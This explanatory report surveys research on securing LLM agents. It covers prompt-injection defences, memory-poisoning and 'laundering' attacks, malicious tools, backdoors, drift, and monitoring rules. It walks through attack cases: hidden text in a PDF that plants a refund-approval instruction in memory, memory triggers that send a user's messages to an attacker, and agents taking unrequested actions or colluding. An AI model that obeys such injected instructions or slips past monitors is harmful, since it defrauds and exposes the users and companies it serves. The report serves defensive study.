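| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |

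These losses of 25 to 51 percentage points are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which says CaMeL performs tasks on AgentDojo about as well as an undefended agent. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference, because CaMeL's planner has to write a working program for data it hasn't seen, and most of the models in the table are small or cheap.

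CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, it reduced completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to describe the format of every tool's output so that the planner could write programs that read it correctly. They also used no data policies, which might have blocked some legitimate actions and reduced completion further.

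The stronger models may also need CaMeL less against simple attacks. With no defence, fixed attacks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

### Assuming that injection will succeed

CaMeL is one of several designs built on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

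| Pattern | How it works | What an injection may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan then execute | The agent commits to a list of actions before reading outside content | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make that model give the wrong answer about its own document |
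| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that happens before the deletion |

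Two rules of thumb use similar reasoning without prescribing a design. In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information outside. An attacker may be able to trick an agent with all three into sending out the private data, and removing any one of them prevents this.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a bit broader. It allows an agent to do no more than two of these three things in a single session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The office assistant does all three, so the rule requires the approval step for outgoing email.

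A team can apply either rule by answering three questions about its own system. It doesn't need to know whether attackers prefer web pages or calendar invitations, or how they hide their instructions. The reasoning behind the patterns and the rules is roughly this:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore malicious instructions, and determined attackers get past most filters.
2. The designer should therefore assume that an attacker controls whatever the model produces after it has read untrusted text.
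3. The damage is then limited by what that output can cause, which depends on the agent's permissions.
4. Permissions do not change with the attacker's technique, so a longer list of techniques can't change the choice of defence.

This is the best argument for stopping threat analysis early. It also explains why a team might prefer privilege separation without estimating what share of attacks a filter would recognise.

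*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests the second and third steps directly. In one scenario, the attacker has completely compromised the model. With only filters and special prompts, every attack succeeded and the average harm was 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. With strict rules enforced outside the model, 23.1% of attacks still succeeded, but the average harm was 0.69 and none of the actions were severe. Against an attacker with 25 attempts, the filters did no better than no defence. The simulation assumed that filters weaken with repeated attempts, so this last result is less persuasive than the results for the external rules, which don't depend on that assumption.

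Some evidence also supports Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call based on the user's request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. But the researchers wrote that attack by hand, and a more persistent attacker might have succeeded more often.

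### Harms that remain inside granted permissions

According to the third step of the argument, damage is limited to what the agent has permission to do, but useful agents have permission to do a lot. In the three AgentDojo settings that Ma and colleagues used, only 17 of the 57 tasks specified the action and all its details. Another 36 left the agent to find a detail, such as an amount or a recipient, in outside content, and four did not specify the action.

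For example, when a user authorises an agent to pay a bill, the agent's plan includes the payment, but the account number has to come from the bill. If an attacker has changed the number, the agent can follow its plan and still pay the wrong person. A policy that only accepts account numbers from the user would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill from a new supplier.

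Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps. An assistant that has already planned to send a schedule to the user's boss will send it to the right person, but an injection in the calendar can change the message. An injected reply to a colleague could contain hidden private data or a request to approve something dangerous. Permissions that look harmless can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can only search for files and move them could move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

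Other harms don't need an external action. A false summary can lead the user to a bad decision, as with the office assistant's poisoned memory about a supplier's contract. Neither rule of thumb prevents this. The lethal trifecta is about data theft, and an agent can satisfy the Rule of Two while reading untrusted pages and giving wrong answers based on them.

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and notes that none of the surveyed papers on access control addresses the problem. Designs that only restrict what untrusted text can do wouldn't help, because the planning model itself makes the mistake.

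So the argument works for lists that divide threats by technique, but not for lists that divide them by harm. Privilege separation has almost the same effect whether an injection is in an email or a web page, but its effect is completely different when the attacker's goal is to alter an email the user requested rather than to send a new one.

### Products that cannot accept the restrictions

The system also has to remain useful enough for the team with the defence in place. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning ahead works for AgentDojo partly because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. The paper introduces a benchmark of 60 shopping, coding and everyday tasks that all require such changes. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the customer to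 log in first.

In Li and colleagues' main comparison, CaMeL completed none of these tasks on any of the four models. With GPT-4o, task completion without an attack was 53.3% with no defence, 30.0% with DRIFT (which makes a plan but can revise it) and 6.7% with Progent. They attribute CaMeL's score to its fixed plans. Setup may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies written for each setting. A company adopting CaMeL would have to plan for that work too.

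The stricter filters did just as badly. Filters are easy to install, but they can make a product unusable. Completion fell to 10.0% with PIGuard and to zero with ProtectAI, because they did not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard-2 preserved ordinary performance, but attacks still succeeded 27.2% of the time.

It's unclear how many real products resemble AgentDyn. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant should very rarely need to choose its actions based on untrusted data, so it would lose little by planning ahead. They found at least one suitable pattern for each of ten example applications, including a CV screener, a customer service chatbot and a coding agent. But they chose the examples themselves, and some of the secure versions can do much less. A database assistant that can't look at its query results can no longer judge whether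 it has enough information to answer the question.

Narrower restrictions may be easier to accept. ROPE lets an agent change its plan, but blocks a tool call if a sensitive detail in it came from untrusted content rather than the user. On the AgentDyn test with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%, while task completion fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Several researchers helped develop both ROPE and AgentDyn, so an independent trial would be useful.

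If a product can't work under any of these restrictions, the team can only use filters, human approval and a better model. Differences between attacks then matter more, because the amount of harm depends largely on how often the filter actually stops attacks.

### Splitting rows by harm

For the office assistant, these results suggest splitting injected instructions into those that start a new action, those that alter a detail of a requested action, and those that only distort an answer. Privilege separation works well against new actions. Catching altered details requires checking where each detail came from, or having the user check the account number before approving a payment. Distorted answers need a different defence, such as showing the user the source of each claim.

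The team might still add a filter to privilege separation. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, adding filters and special prompts to the external rules lowered the success rate of single attempts to 0.3%. These additions made no difference when the attacker had compromised the model, and they reduced ordinary task completion by 4.5%. They could be worthwhile for an assistant that mostly faces careless, widely distributed attacks, but probably not for one that faces a determined attacker.

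For some rows, the team will find few published success rates. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and 11 benchmarks. Most of the evidence was about attacks on single agents through prompts, memory and tools, and less was about attacks that persist over time or exploit the relationship between agents and people. Few of the studies tested defences against adaptive attackers. A team that relies on memory-write rules, or on users to notice a changed account number, will probably have to test those controls itself.

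## Recognising the distinctions that call for a different control

Chu makes the fullest case that a more detailed threat list changes the choice of defences. Chu's survey covers 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and sorts them by the part of the agent an attack targets and by the delay between planting the attack and the harm.

The seven layers are the model itself, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its communication with other agents, the outside components it depends on, and governance, which means logs and accountability. The delay can fall within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions. A fourth class has no limit tied to sessions and combines two rather different things: a dormant backdoor in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and drift, a gradual change in behaviour that no single attack causes.

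This makes 28 cells. Chu also sorted published defences into 15 classes and noted which cells each class claims to cover. In the table, the first number is the number of papers (some appear in several cells) and the second is the number of defence classes.

| Layer | One call | One session | Across sessions | Backdoor or drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Reasoning | 9 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
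| Memory | 8 / 2 | 9 / 2 | 6 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| Tools | 13 / 4 | 8 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Other agents | 7 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Outside components | 8 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Governance | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 |

Seven cells have no defence. A team that lists its threats only as "prompt injection" or "poisoning" can't tell which cell they fall in, so it might choose a control that works in a different one.

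### What the theorem assumes

Chu supports this with a theorem. Suppose a defence d reads only the data of one layer, and an attack a changes only the data of another. Then

P(d raises an alarm | a) = P(d raises an alarm | no attack)

Because the attack changes nothing that the defence reads, the defence raises alarms exactly as often as it would without an attack. This is why the office assistant's mail filter misses malicious tool descriptions.

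Chu's theorem is hard to dispute, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the defence reads only one layer. Chu thinks this is true of most deployed defences, but the office assistant's monitoring reads inputs, tool calls and costs together. The second is that the attack leaves every other layer unchanged, and few harmful attacks do so for long. A poisoned memory that makes the assistant forward invoices eventually produces a tool call, which a control on tool calls can stop. The theorem excludes attacks that cross layers, but Chu says dangerous attacks often do.

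The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on a single filter, but a much weaker one against approval steps and sandboxes, which are placed where attacks from many layers converge.

Within the tool layer, the survey supports drawing fewer distinctions. Chu attributes every documented attack there to one flaw: the agent treats a tool's output as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. This shared cause matters more than whether the text came from a web page, a file or a project's metadata, and the recommended remedy for all of these attacks is to label tool output as untrusted. More detailed analysis is useful mostly for distinguishing between layers and between time scales.

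### Injection now and injection later

In one of Chu's examples, a customer sends a support agent a PDF receipt containing tiny text that instructs the agent to remember to approve the customer's refunds above $500 without checking them. The agent handles the ticket normally and stores the instruction. Six weeks later it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Both sessions look routine in the logs.

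Describing a threat broadly as prompt injection suggests a filter on documents or a design that separates planning from reading during the session. If the threat is identified more narrowly as memory poisoning across sessions, it calls for controls on the memory itself, such as rules about who can write to it and a record of where each entry came from.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured the difference on eight models. One defence imitated designs like CaMeL, which track untrusted data within a session, and treated stored memories as clean. Against it, direct attacks through memory succeeded 84% of the time and disguised ones 68%, exactly the same rates as with no defence. This result follows almost automatically from treating memories as clean, so it doesn't rule out extending CaMeL to memory. But a team that adopts a single-session design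 and later switches on memory could lose its protection without noticing.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) tested an attack in which an email plants an instruction in an assistant's memory. The instruction does nothing until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and then makes the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. Without memory defences, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. Four memory defences reduced this to 0–5% in most configurations, though they sometimes made the assistant much less useful. Telling the model to be careful is less dependable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently across models and against adaptive attacks.

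The distinction matters less for the office assistant than these figures suggest, because emails prompted by an old memory also need approval. It does matter for distorted answers and for any action the assistant can take without approval.

### A malicious supplier and malicious content

Chu classifies two real incidents under an older OWASP category, "insecure plugin design". In the first, the sixteenth version of the email tool began copying messages to an attacker. In the second, text planted in a software project's files caused GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to run an attacker's commands.

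The shared label suggests auditing and signing software packages. That does little in the Copilot case, because a genuine assistant can still follow instructions in a malicious file. Chu recommends using a sandbox there and marking file contents as untrusted. For the email tool, Chu recommends checking each tool's hash before loading it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

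Malicious code in the email tool can also bypass user approval, a control that works well against malicious content. Suppose the office assistant's user approves a message to a colleague. The tool already has permission to send mail, so its code can add a second recipient after the approval without the user seeing anything odd. The team's table lists malicious tool descriptions, which privilege separation covers, but omits malicious tool code, which privilege separation doesn't cover.

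The team could add that row and a control that pins each tool to a reviewed version. With that control in place, the bad release would have failed the hash check. But pinning only helps if someone reads the new code before approving it, and Chu lists a compromised supplier among the risks that remain.

### A dormant backdoor and gradual drift

Chu uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent that passes its safety tests and later acts against its owner's wishes. The analogy with a disloyal employee suggests watching the agent's behaviour.

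Monitoring suits drift because an agent that keeps learning from unrepresentative experience changes gradually, and records from many sessions can reveal the change. In a simulation that Chu cites, behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though Chu treats this figure as an order of magnitude.

A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets its trigger, so until then there is nothing unusual to record. Chu therefore calls for checking where the model's files came from and inspecting its weights, but concedes that no proposed defence reliably removes such backdoors. The survey is inconsistent here, because it also recommends long-term monitoring against backdoors. Monitoring might still catch what the model does after the trigger, if the action is visibly wrong.

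A company that rents its model can't inspect the weights. Distinguishing backdoors from drift might affect which provider it chooses, but it doesn't give the company any new controls to use. Sandboxes and approval steps apply to a model's actions whether or not the model is backdoored.

### The seven recipes

Chu gives "recipes" for seven kinds of threat. Each recipe is a set of controls that a team must use together. The recipes have 27 entries in all, and the table groups those that a team could meet with the same work.

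| Threat | Controls also in another recipe | Controls only in this recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Tool sandbox; human approval | Separate channels for instructions and data; filter on tool output |
| Memory poisoned across sessions | – | Limits on access; agreement between sources; record of origin; ranking by trust |
| Malicious tool supplier | Tool sandbox; action log | Hash check; signed tool description |
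| Jailbreak spreading between agents | Models from different families; monitoring for correlated behaviour | Signed messages; isolated channels |
| Dormant backdoor | Long-term monitoring | Verified model files; audits of fine-tuning; inspection of weights |
| Covert collusion between agents | Models from different families; monitoring for correlated behaviour | Restricted output formats |
| Agent with the wrong goals | Action log; long-term monitoring; human approval | – |

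Six controls appear in more than one recipe, and 14 appear in only one. The recipe for poisoned memory shares no controls with the others, which is the survey's strongest evidence for keeping that threat separate.

The count depends on how broadly one defines a control, as it did with the OWASP playbooks. If all sandboxes count as one control, all checks of origin or signature as another, and all monitoring of behaviour as a third, six kinds of control account for 19 of the 27 entries. A team choosing between kinds of control would find a lot of repetition, while a team choosing products would have 20 separate things to consider. Few teams need all 20. For example, the office assistant works alone, so its team can ignore the recipes for spreading jailbreaks and collusion.

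### How far to trust the empty cells

Chu did all the coding alone. To test how much this affects the results, the survey recodes the eight least certain papers and simulates other errors. The share of work on the least-studied threats stays below 9%. But these checks vary only the paper counts, and the empty cells depend on where Chu placed the defences.

Classifying defences by where they act is difficult. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had two people independently code the same 98 sources. The two agreed on an attack's main class 79% of the time, but on where a safeguard acts only 41% of the time. Those figures include only records that both people identified. With a second coder, Chu could easily have had a different set of empty cells.

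Some cells look empty mainly because of such choices. Chu lists safety training as acting within one call, although the training presumably affects every call in a session. That classification helps leave the model's other three cells without a defence. The survey lists tools for inspecting a model's internal workings under reasoning rather than under the model, so the backdoor cell is empty even though the survey's recommended defences against backdoors include inspecting the weights.

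The survey also found few defences, with 18 defence papers by one count and 15 by another. Each class is based on a single paper, and six more cells have only one class, so one missed or misplaced paper could have changed the findings. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found 60 defence methods in a review of about the same size, and some might fill a gap.

Chu also errs in the other direction, by undercounting the undefended cells that contain documented attacks. Chu says that three of the seven do, and names those for tools, other agents and outside components. But the three undefended cells for the model also contain nine, four and six papers, though these counts include defences and benchmarks as well as attacks. Chu places NeuroStrike, an attack on the neurons behind a model's safe behaviour, in the backdoor cell, and uses *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known demonstration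 of backdoors, as a worked example for both that cell and the one for attacks across sessions. Adding these two cells brings the total to at least five of the seven by the survey's own coding.

Even the full cells record only what defences claim to cover, and Chu calls the result an upper bound. Truong-Le and colleagues give an idea of how far actual coverage might fall below it. They found 660 links between a specific attack and a specific safeguard. Researchers had tested 278 of them, and the protection was strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

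### Threats with no control

If a row in a team's table is still empty after this checking, no selection of controls can cover that threat, so the row doesn't help the team choose between selections. The team can only remove the feature that creates the threat or accept the risk. If the office assistant's team had no way to limit false memories, it could switch off memory between sessions or run the assistant knowing that some answers might be wrong.

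In practice, these options overlap. The strictest defence that Das and colleagues tested stopped every attack in every configuration, but they warn that it can reduce usefulness unacceptably for some tasks. For a user who depends on those tasks, using that defence is close to having no memory feature.

An empty row is more useful to a researcher, because it shows which control to invent. Chu sorts the gaps by difficulty. Tool certification mostly needs agreement on standards, whereas a general detector for covert collusion may be impossible to build from the agents' behaviour alone. Another gap was the lack of any benchmark for attacks that cross sessions, but *Trojan Hippo Bench* and *MemSecBench* (2026) now cover these. *MemSecBench* follows a malicious memory from the first write to the harm and the repair. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran 155 series of sessions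 on five memory systems and found all five vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, only 16 repair a compromised system or help an organisation recover, while 247 try to prevent attacks. A company that finds a poisoned memory has little published work to help it clean up what the memory has already affected.

### A new threat that led to a new control

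Louck's work on memory shows how a more precise description of a threat can lead to a control. Earlier defences judged a stored memory by its content or by a record of its source. Louck described an attack called laundering that gets around both. For example, an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves a summary in its own words, which looks like its own harmless note and is no longer linked to the web page. An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat the text, or plant it in several places so that multiple sources seem to support it.

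Two older defences, scoring the content and tracking the derivation, each stopped every direct attack in Louck's main test but let through 68% and 47% of laundered attacks respectively. A team that listed memory poisoning as a single threat and tested only direct attacks would have seen both defences stop every attack.

Louck's replacement works in three steps:

1. When the agent stores something, the system attaches a permanent label showing where it came from.
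2. Anything the agent later derives from untrusted material inherits the untrusted label, however harmless the new text looks.
3. Untrusted material can't trigger a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data unless two independent trusted sources confirm the details or the user authorises that exact action.

No attack of either kind succeeded, and the agent still carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Without the labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the route for confirming untrusted information, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

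Louck designed both the laundering attacks and the control, which might have made the control look more effective than it is. However, the control also stopped all 1,152 attempts using four attacks published by other researchers. Those attacks succeeded 38% of the time against an undefended agent. The control relies on the system labelling origins correctly, and it doesn't prevent distorted answers.

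The design also belongs to an existing family of defences. It applies information-flow control, an established discipline that CaMeL uses within a session, and Louck acknowledges that earlier systems tagged memories by origin. Learning about laundering would tell someone little new if they were choosing between a filter and privilege separation, but they would need to know about it to choose between two products marketed as protecting an agent's memory.

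### A test for distinctions that matter

These cases suggest three questions to ask before splitting a threat:

1. **Does the attack enter at a different point?** A check only works on material that passes through it.
2. **Does the attack persist for longer?** A control that forgets everything at the end of a session can't connect a planted instruction with later harm.
3. **Does the attack use a different permission?** A limit on what the agent may do doesn't bind a supplier's code or the user.

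If all three answers are no, the split is unlikely to change the choice of controls. The table applies the questions to some of the office assistant's threats.

| Possible split | Entry | Persistence | Permission | Split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text or encoded text | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Web page or email, with one filter for both | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Web page or tool description | Different | Different | Same | Yes |
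| Instruction that acts now or goes into memory | Same | Different | Same | Yes |
| Malicious tool description or malicious tool code | Same | Same | Agent's or supplier's | Yes |
| New payment or altered account number | Same | Same | Agent's general permission or the user's approval of one payment | Yes |

Other researchers use similar criteria to organise threats. Baek and colleagues record, among other things, the boundary through which an attack enters and the part of the system it affects. Truong-Le and colleagues count two attacks as different if they differ in mechanism, or in details such as the attacker's access, the point of entry or what activates the attack, but not if they differ only in wording, goal or damage. That is sensible for a catalogue, but it could merge the last two threats in the table, even though privilege separation stops only the first of them. The question about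 permission is meant to distinguish such threats.

Answering yes to one of these questions is a reason to fill in the new rows, but doesn't by itself mean the team needs another control. For example, an instruction stored in memory persists longer than one that takes effect immediately, but the office assistant's approval step holds the resulting email in both cases. The questions are a quick way to find splits that might fail the formal condition for a harmless refinement.

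Two attacks can have the same entry point, persistence and permission but need different controls. The rate limit in Maiorano's experiment stopped a scanner, but an attacker slow enough to stay under the limit would match the scanner in all three respects. A team that relies on a control with a threshold, such as a rate limit or a spending cap, should also ask whether an attack could stay below it.

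## Writing monitoring rules, where each new technique can still matter

The office assistant's table has one column for monitoring, with a mark in every row. That column stands for a set of rules, each raising an alarm when a particular pattern appears in the logs. A new attack technique may therefore need a new rule even if the team's preventive controls already deal with it.

### 44 mitigations and 703 detection strategies

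MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has separate entries for preventing attacks and for detecting them. Its mitigations are measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Its detection strategies, which MITRE introduced in October 2025, describe how to spot a technique. The table gives the totals for ATT&CK's "enterprise matrix", which covers company systems, from MITRE's release notes for April 2024, October 2025, April 2026 and October 2026.

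| Release | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Detection strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 637 | 43 | – |
| October 2025 | 691 | 44 | 691 |
| April 2026 | 697 | 44 | 697 |
| October 2026 | 706 | 44 | 703 |

The number of mitigations has been stable for even longer. MITRE listed 40 in July 2019, and the total has risen by only four in seven years. The number of techniques and sub-techniques has grown by 65% since MITRE's July 2020 release, which listed 428.

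These totals exaggerate the contrast, though. According to MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX*, which documents the catalogue's data format, each detection strategy belongs to exactly one technique, so the two counts match by design. The small number of mitigations is also partly an editorial choice. Until July 2019, MITRE wrote separate mitigation advice for each technique. It then split up that advice and sorted it into 40 categories. Someone could presumably sort the detection strategies into a few dozen categories as well.

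### Why a rule needs particular traces

The rules that security companies write are better evidence. For *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues collected 2,251 rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022. These products watch a company's computers for signs of attack, and their developers label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it is meant to detect. Of these rules, 84.5% had only one label. Each product had roughly five to nine rules per technique it covered, and Carbon Black had 142 for a single technique. Detection therefore reverses the usual pattern of many threats and few controls.

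For example, one of the Carbon Black rules looks for the Windows program that manages event logs being run with a command to clear them, and ignores two common legitimate uses. The rule covers one way of deleting logs, and other ways leave different traces. A preventive measure, copying the logs straight to a machine that the attacker's account can't change, works however the attacker tries to delete the originals.

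A rule also depends on what the log contains. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched a company's web traffic logs for a file's hash. The search could not have found anything because those logs don't record hashes.

A narrow rule can still cover many variations of an attack if they all share one step. Elastic (2025) wrote a rule for newly disclosed flaws in a printing system. The rule raises an alarm when a certain printing program starts a command shell, and it caught all 33 of the company's own test attacks. Splitting those attacks into 33 threat types would not have helped the rule catch more of them. But someone had to study the flaws to know which program to watch.

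### What "coverage" hides

Commercial vendors don't try to write rules for anything close to all 706 entries, even though new techniques can need new rules. Virkud and colleagues compared the vendors' products with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK at the time, excluding sub-techniques.

| Product | Rules | Techniques with a rule | Techniques with a high-rated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | 46% |
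| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

The last column counts only rules that the developers rated high or critical, because analysts are less likely to act on the rest. The ratings are risk scores for Splunk and Elastic, but Carbon Black has only severity scores, which don't account for how likely an alarm is to be right. For Splunk and Elastic, about half of the apparent coverage came from rules that a busy analyst might ignore.

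Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues looked for the reasons in MITRE's descriptions of these techniques, and gave some techniques more than one. For 21 techniques there was no effective way to detect them, and MITRE notes the difficulty in its entries for 14 of these. Thirteen target infrastructure other than the computers that the products monitor. Eight take place on somebody else's systems, as when an attacker reads a company's social media pages. These are good reasons for a team not to write a rule for a technique. Another nine depend on the applications that a particular customer runs, so the customer may be able to write a rule even though the supplier can't.

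Coverage figures are also hard to compare, because developers label similar rules differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a known software flaw, that at least two products had rules for. The products had no technique label in common for 19 of these threats, and their labels matched completely for only one. Elastic and Splunk, for example, had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic labelled its rule as a sign of an attacker controlling the computer remotely, while Splunk labelled its rule as a sign of data theft. A gap in a coverage chart may therefore reflect only a difference in labelling.

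A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure", an interpretation that the study's findings don't support.

### Techniques that nobody reports

A team could instead start with the techniques that attackers are known to use. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 public sources of statistics from 2022 and 2023. Together, these sources left out 36% of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques.

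Attackers may still use the unreported techniques. Companies that manage security for others or respond to incidents reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated data or public information, so the statistics depend on who is reporting. Many reports may also name only the broad technique, which would make its sub-techniques look unused. Cyentia treats the missing entries as blind spots in the reporting. Still, the figures are a reason to give the unreported techniques low priority, especially if detecting them would be expensive.

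Common techniques aren't always good candidates for rules either. Account discovery, in which an attacker lists the accounts on a system, was one of the three most frequent techniques in Cyentia's study, but administrators list accounts too. MITRE's CTID calls a technique ambiguous if you can't tell from the usual data whether the person using it means harm. A rule for such a technique needs context, such as what the same account did just before. Splitting the technique into narrower ones wouldn't supply that context.

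### Measuring how much of a technique the rules detect

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains the method for measuring detection that CTID published in September. The method divides each technique into implementations, or distinct ways of carrying it out. An attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can create the scheduled task with a command, with a script, from a task file or by editing the system's settings directly. ATT&CK counts these as the same technique, but they leave different traces. If a team's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, implementation coverage is 2/8, whereas an ordinary coverage chart would mark the technique as covered.

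The method also scores each rule on robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it would be for an attacker to avoid producing the signal the rule detects, and precision is how well that signal separates attacks from normal activity. A rule can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, every attacker may have to produce a signal that hundreds of employees also produce each day.

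The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has built a calculator that produces all three figures from a team's rules. CTID's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applied the approach to 144 published rules for Windows and concluded that technique labels alone do not show the depth or quality of detection.

Writing monitoring rules is the clearest case in conventional security for using more detail than the published threat list gives. An implementation is more specific than a sub-technique, and a team needs to know the implementations to see which rules are missing. But the score has the same weakness as any other count of threats. The 2/8 would become 2/12 if someone identified four more implementations, although the team's rules would be no worse. Feffer explains that a language model divided the source material into implementations, so another model or prompt might have divided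 it differently.

### What an agent's logs record

Ordinary monitoring products record that a program wrote a file or opened a network connection, but not what a user asked an LLM agent to do, so an analyst can't easily tell a theft from a normal task. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber built to address this problem. It had run for more than ten months and handled over 10,000 agent sessions a day.

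ADR collects four kinds of record from the files that coding agents store on employees' computers:

- the user's prompts
- the agent's written reasoning
- each tool call, with its inputs and results
- the tools and software packages available to the agent

Linking these records makes new kinds of detection possible. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads a private login key and then contacts an outside website, each step might look normal on its own, but comparing the steps with the request reveals the problem. The records are sensitive, so Uber removes passwords and keys from them where it can and lets only security staff read them.

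A language model first screens every session and passes any that isn't clearly harmless to a second model. The second model investigates and can look up the tool's source code, company policies and a library of known attack techniques. On a benchmark, the system detected 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks.

ADR detected all five attempts to bypass security controls but only one of five attacks that abused permissions. These numbers are small, but a team that knew only the overall detection rate of 67% would have missed the difference.

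Li, Hu and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time. Without the library of known techniques, the detection rate fell from 67% to 59%, so the system still found most of the attacks. This test comes close to directly measuring how much detailed threat knowledge helps a monitor. Removing access to the tools' source code had a slightly larger effect, reducing the rate to 57%, so knowing what the company's own tools do was at least as useful as knowing the attackers' techniques.

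### Specific checks, general checks and false alarms

Some monitoring of agents looks for one known problem. Uber's system found hundreds of passwords and keys that employees or their agents had sent outside the company. Uber then added a simple check that blocks a prompt before it leaves if it contains a string that resembles a known type of key or is random enough to be one. Of the 212 strings the check flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%, but precision doesn't measure how many keys it missed. Li, Hu and colleagues note that checks like this work for fixed patterns but fail when detection requires understanding what a tool does.

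Other monitors look for any departure from normal behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes one that extracts the stable steps in an agent's normal work, then checks whether new sessions satisfy the conditions for those steps. On the paper's own benchmark, it did better than a general-purpose language model asked to find the anomalies. Building such a monitor requires a lot of information about the agent but little about attacks. In principle, it can detect an unlisted technique, provided the technique makes the agent behave unusually.

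Monitoring rules also raise false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test of generic monitoring rules on recorded agent sessions. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce more than 2,900 false alarms.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found the same problem with monitors trained only on healthy runs. They needed almost no resources to run, but they required a new baseline for each deployment and always produced some false alarms. Dubey therefore added fixed checks, including one that tests whether a tool's result has a form the tool could have produced. This check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's information. It needs no list of attack techniques because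 it tests a property of the tool. A team can therefore reduce false alarms by describing its own system more exactly, without listing every attack.

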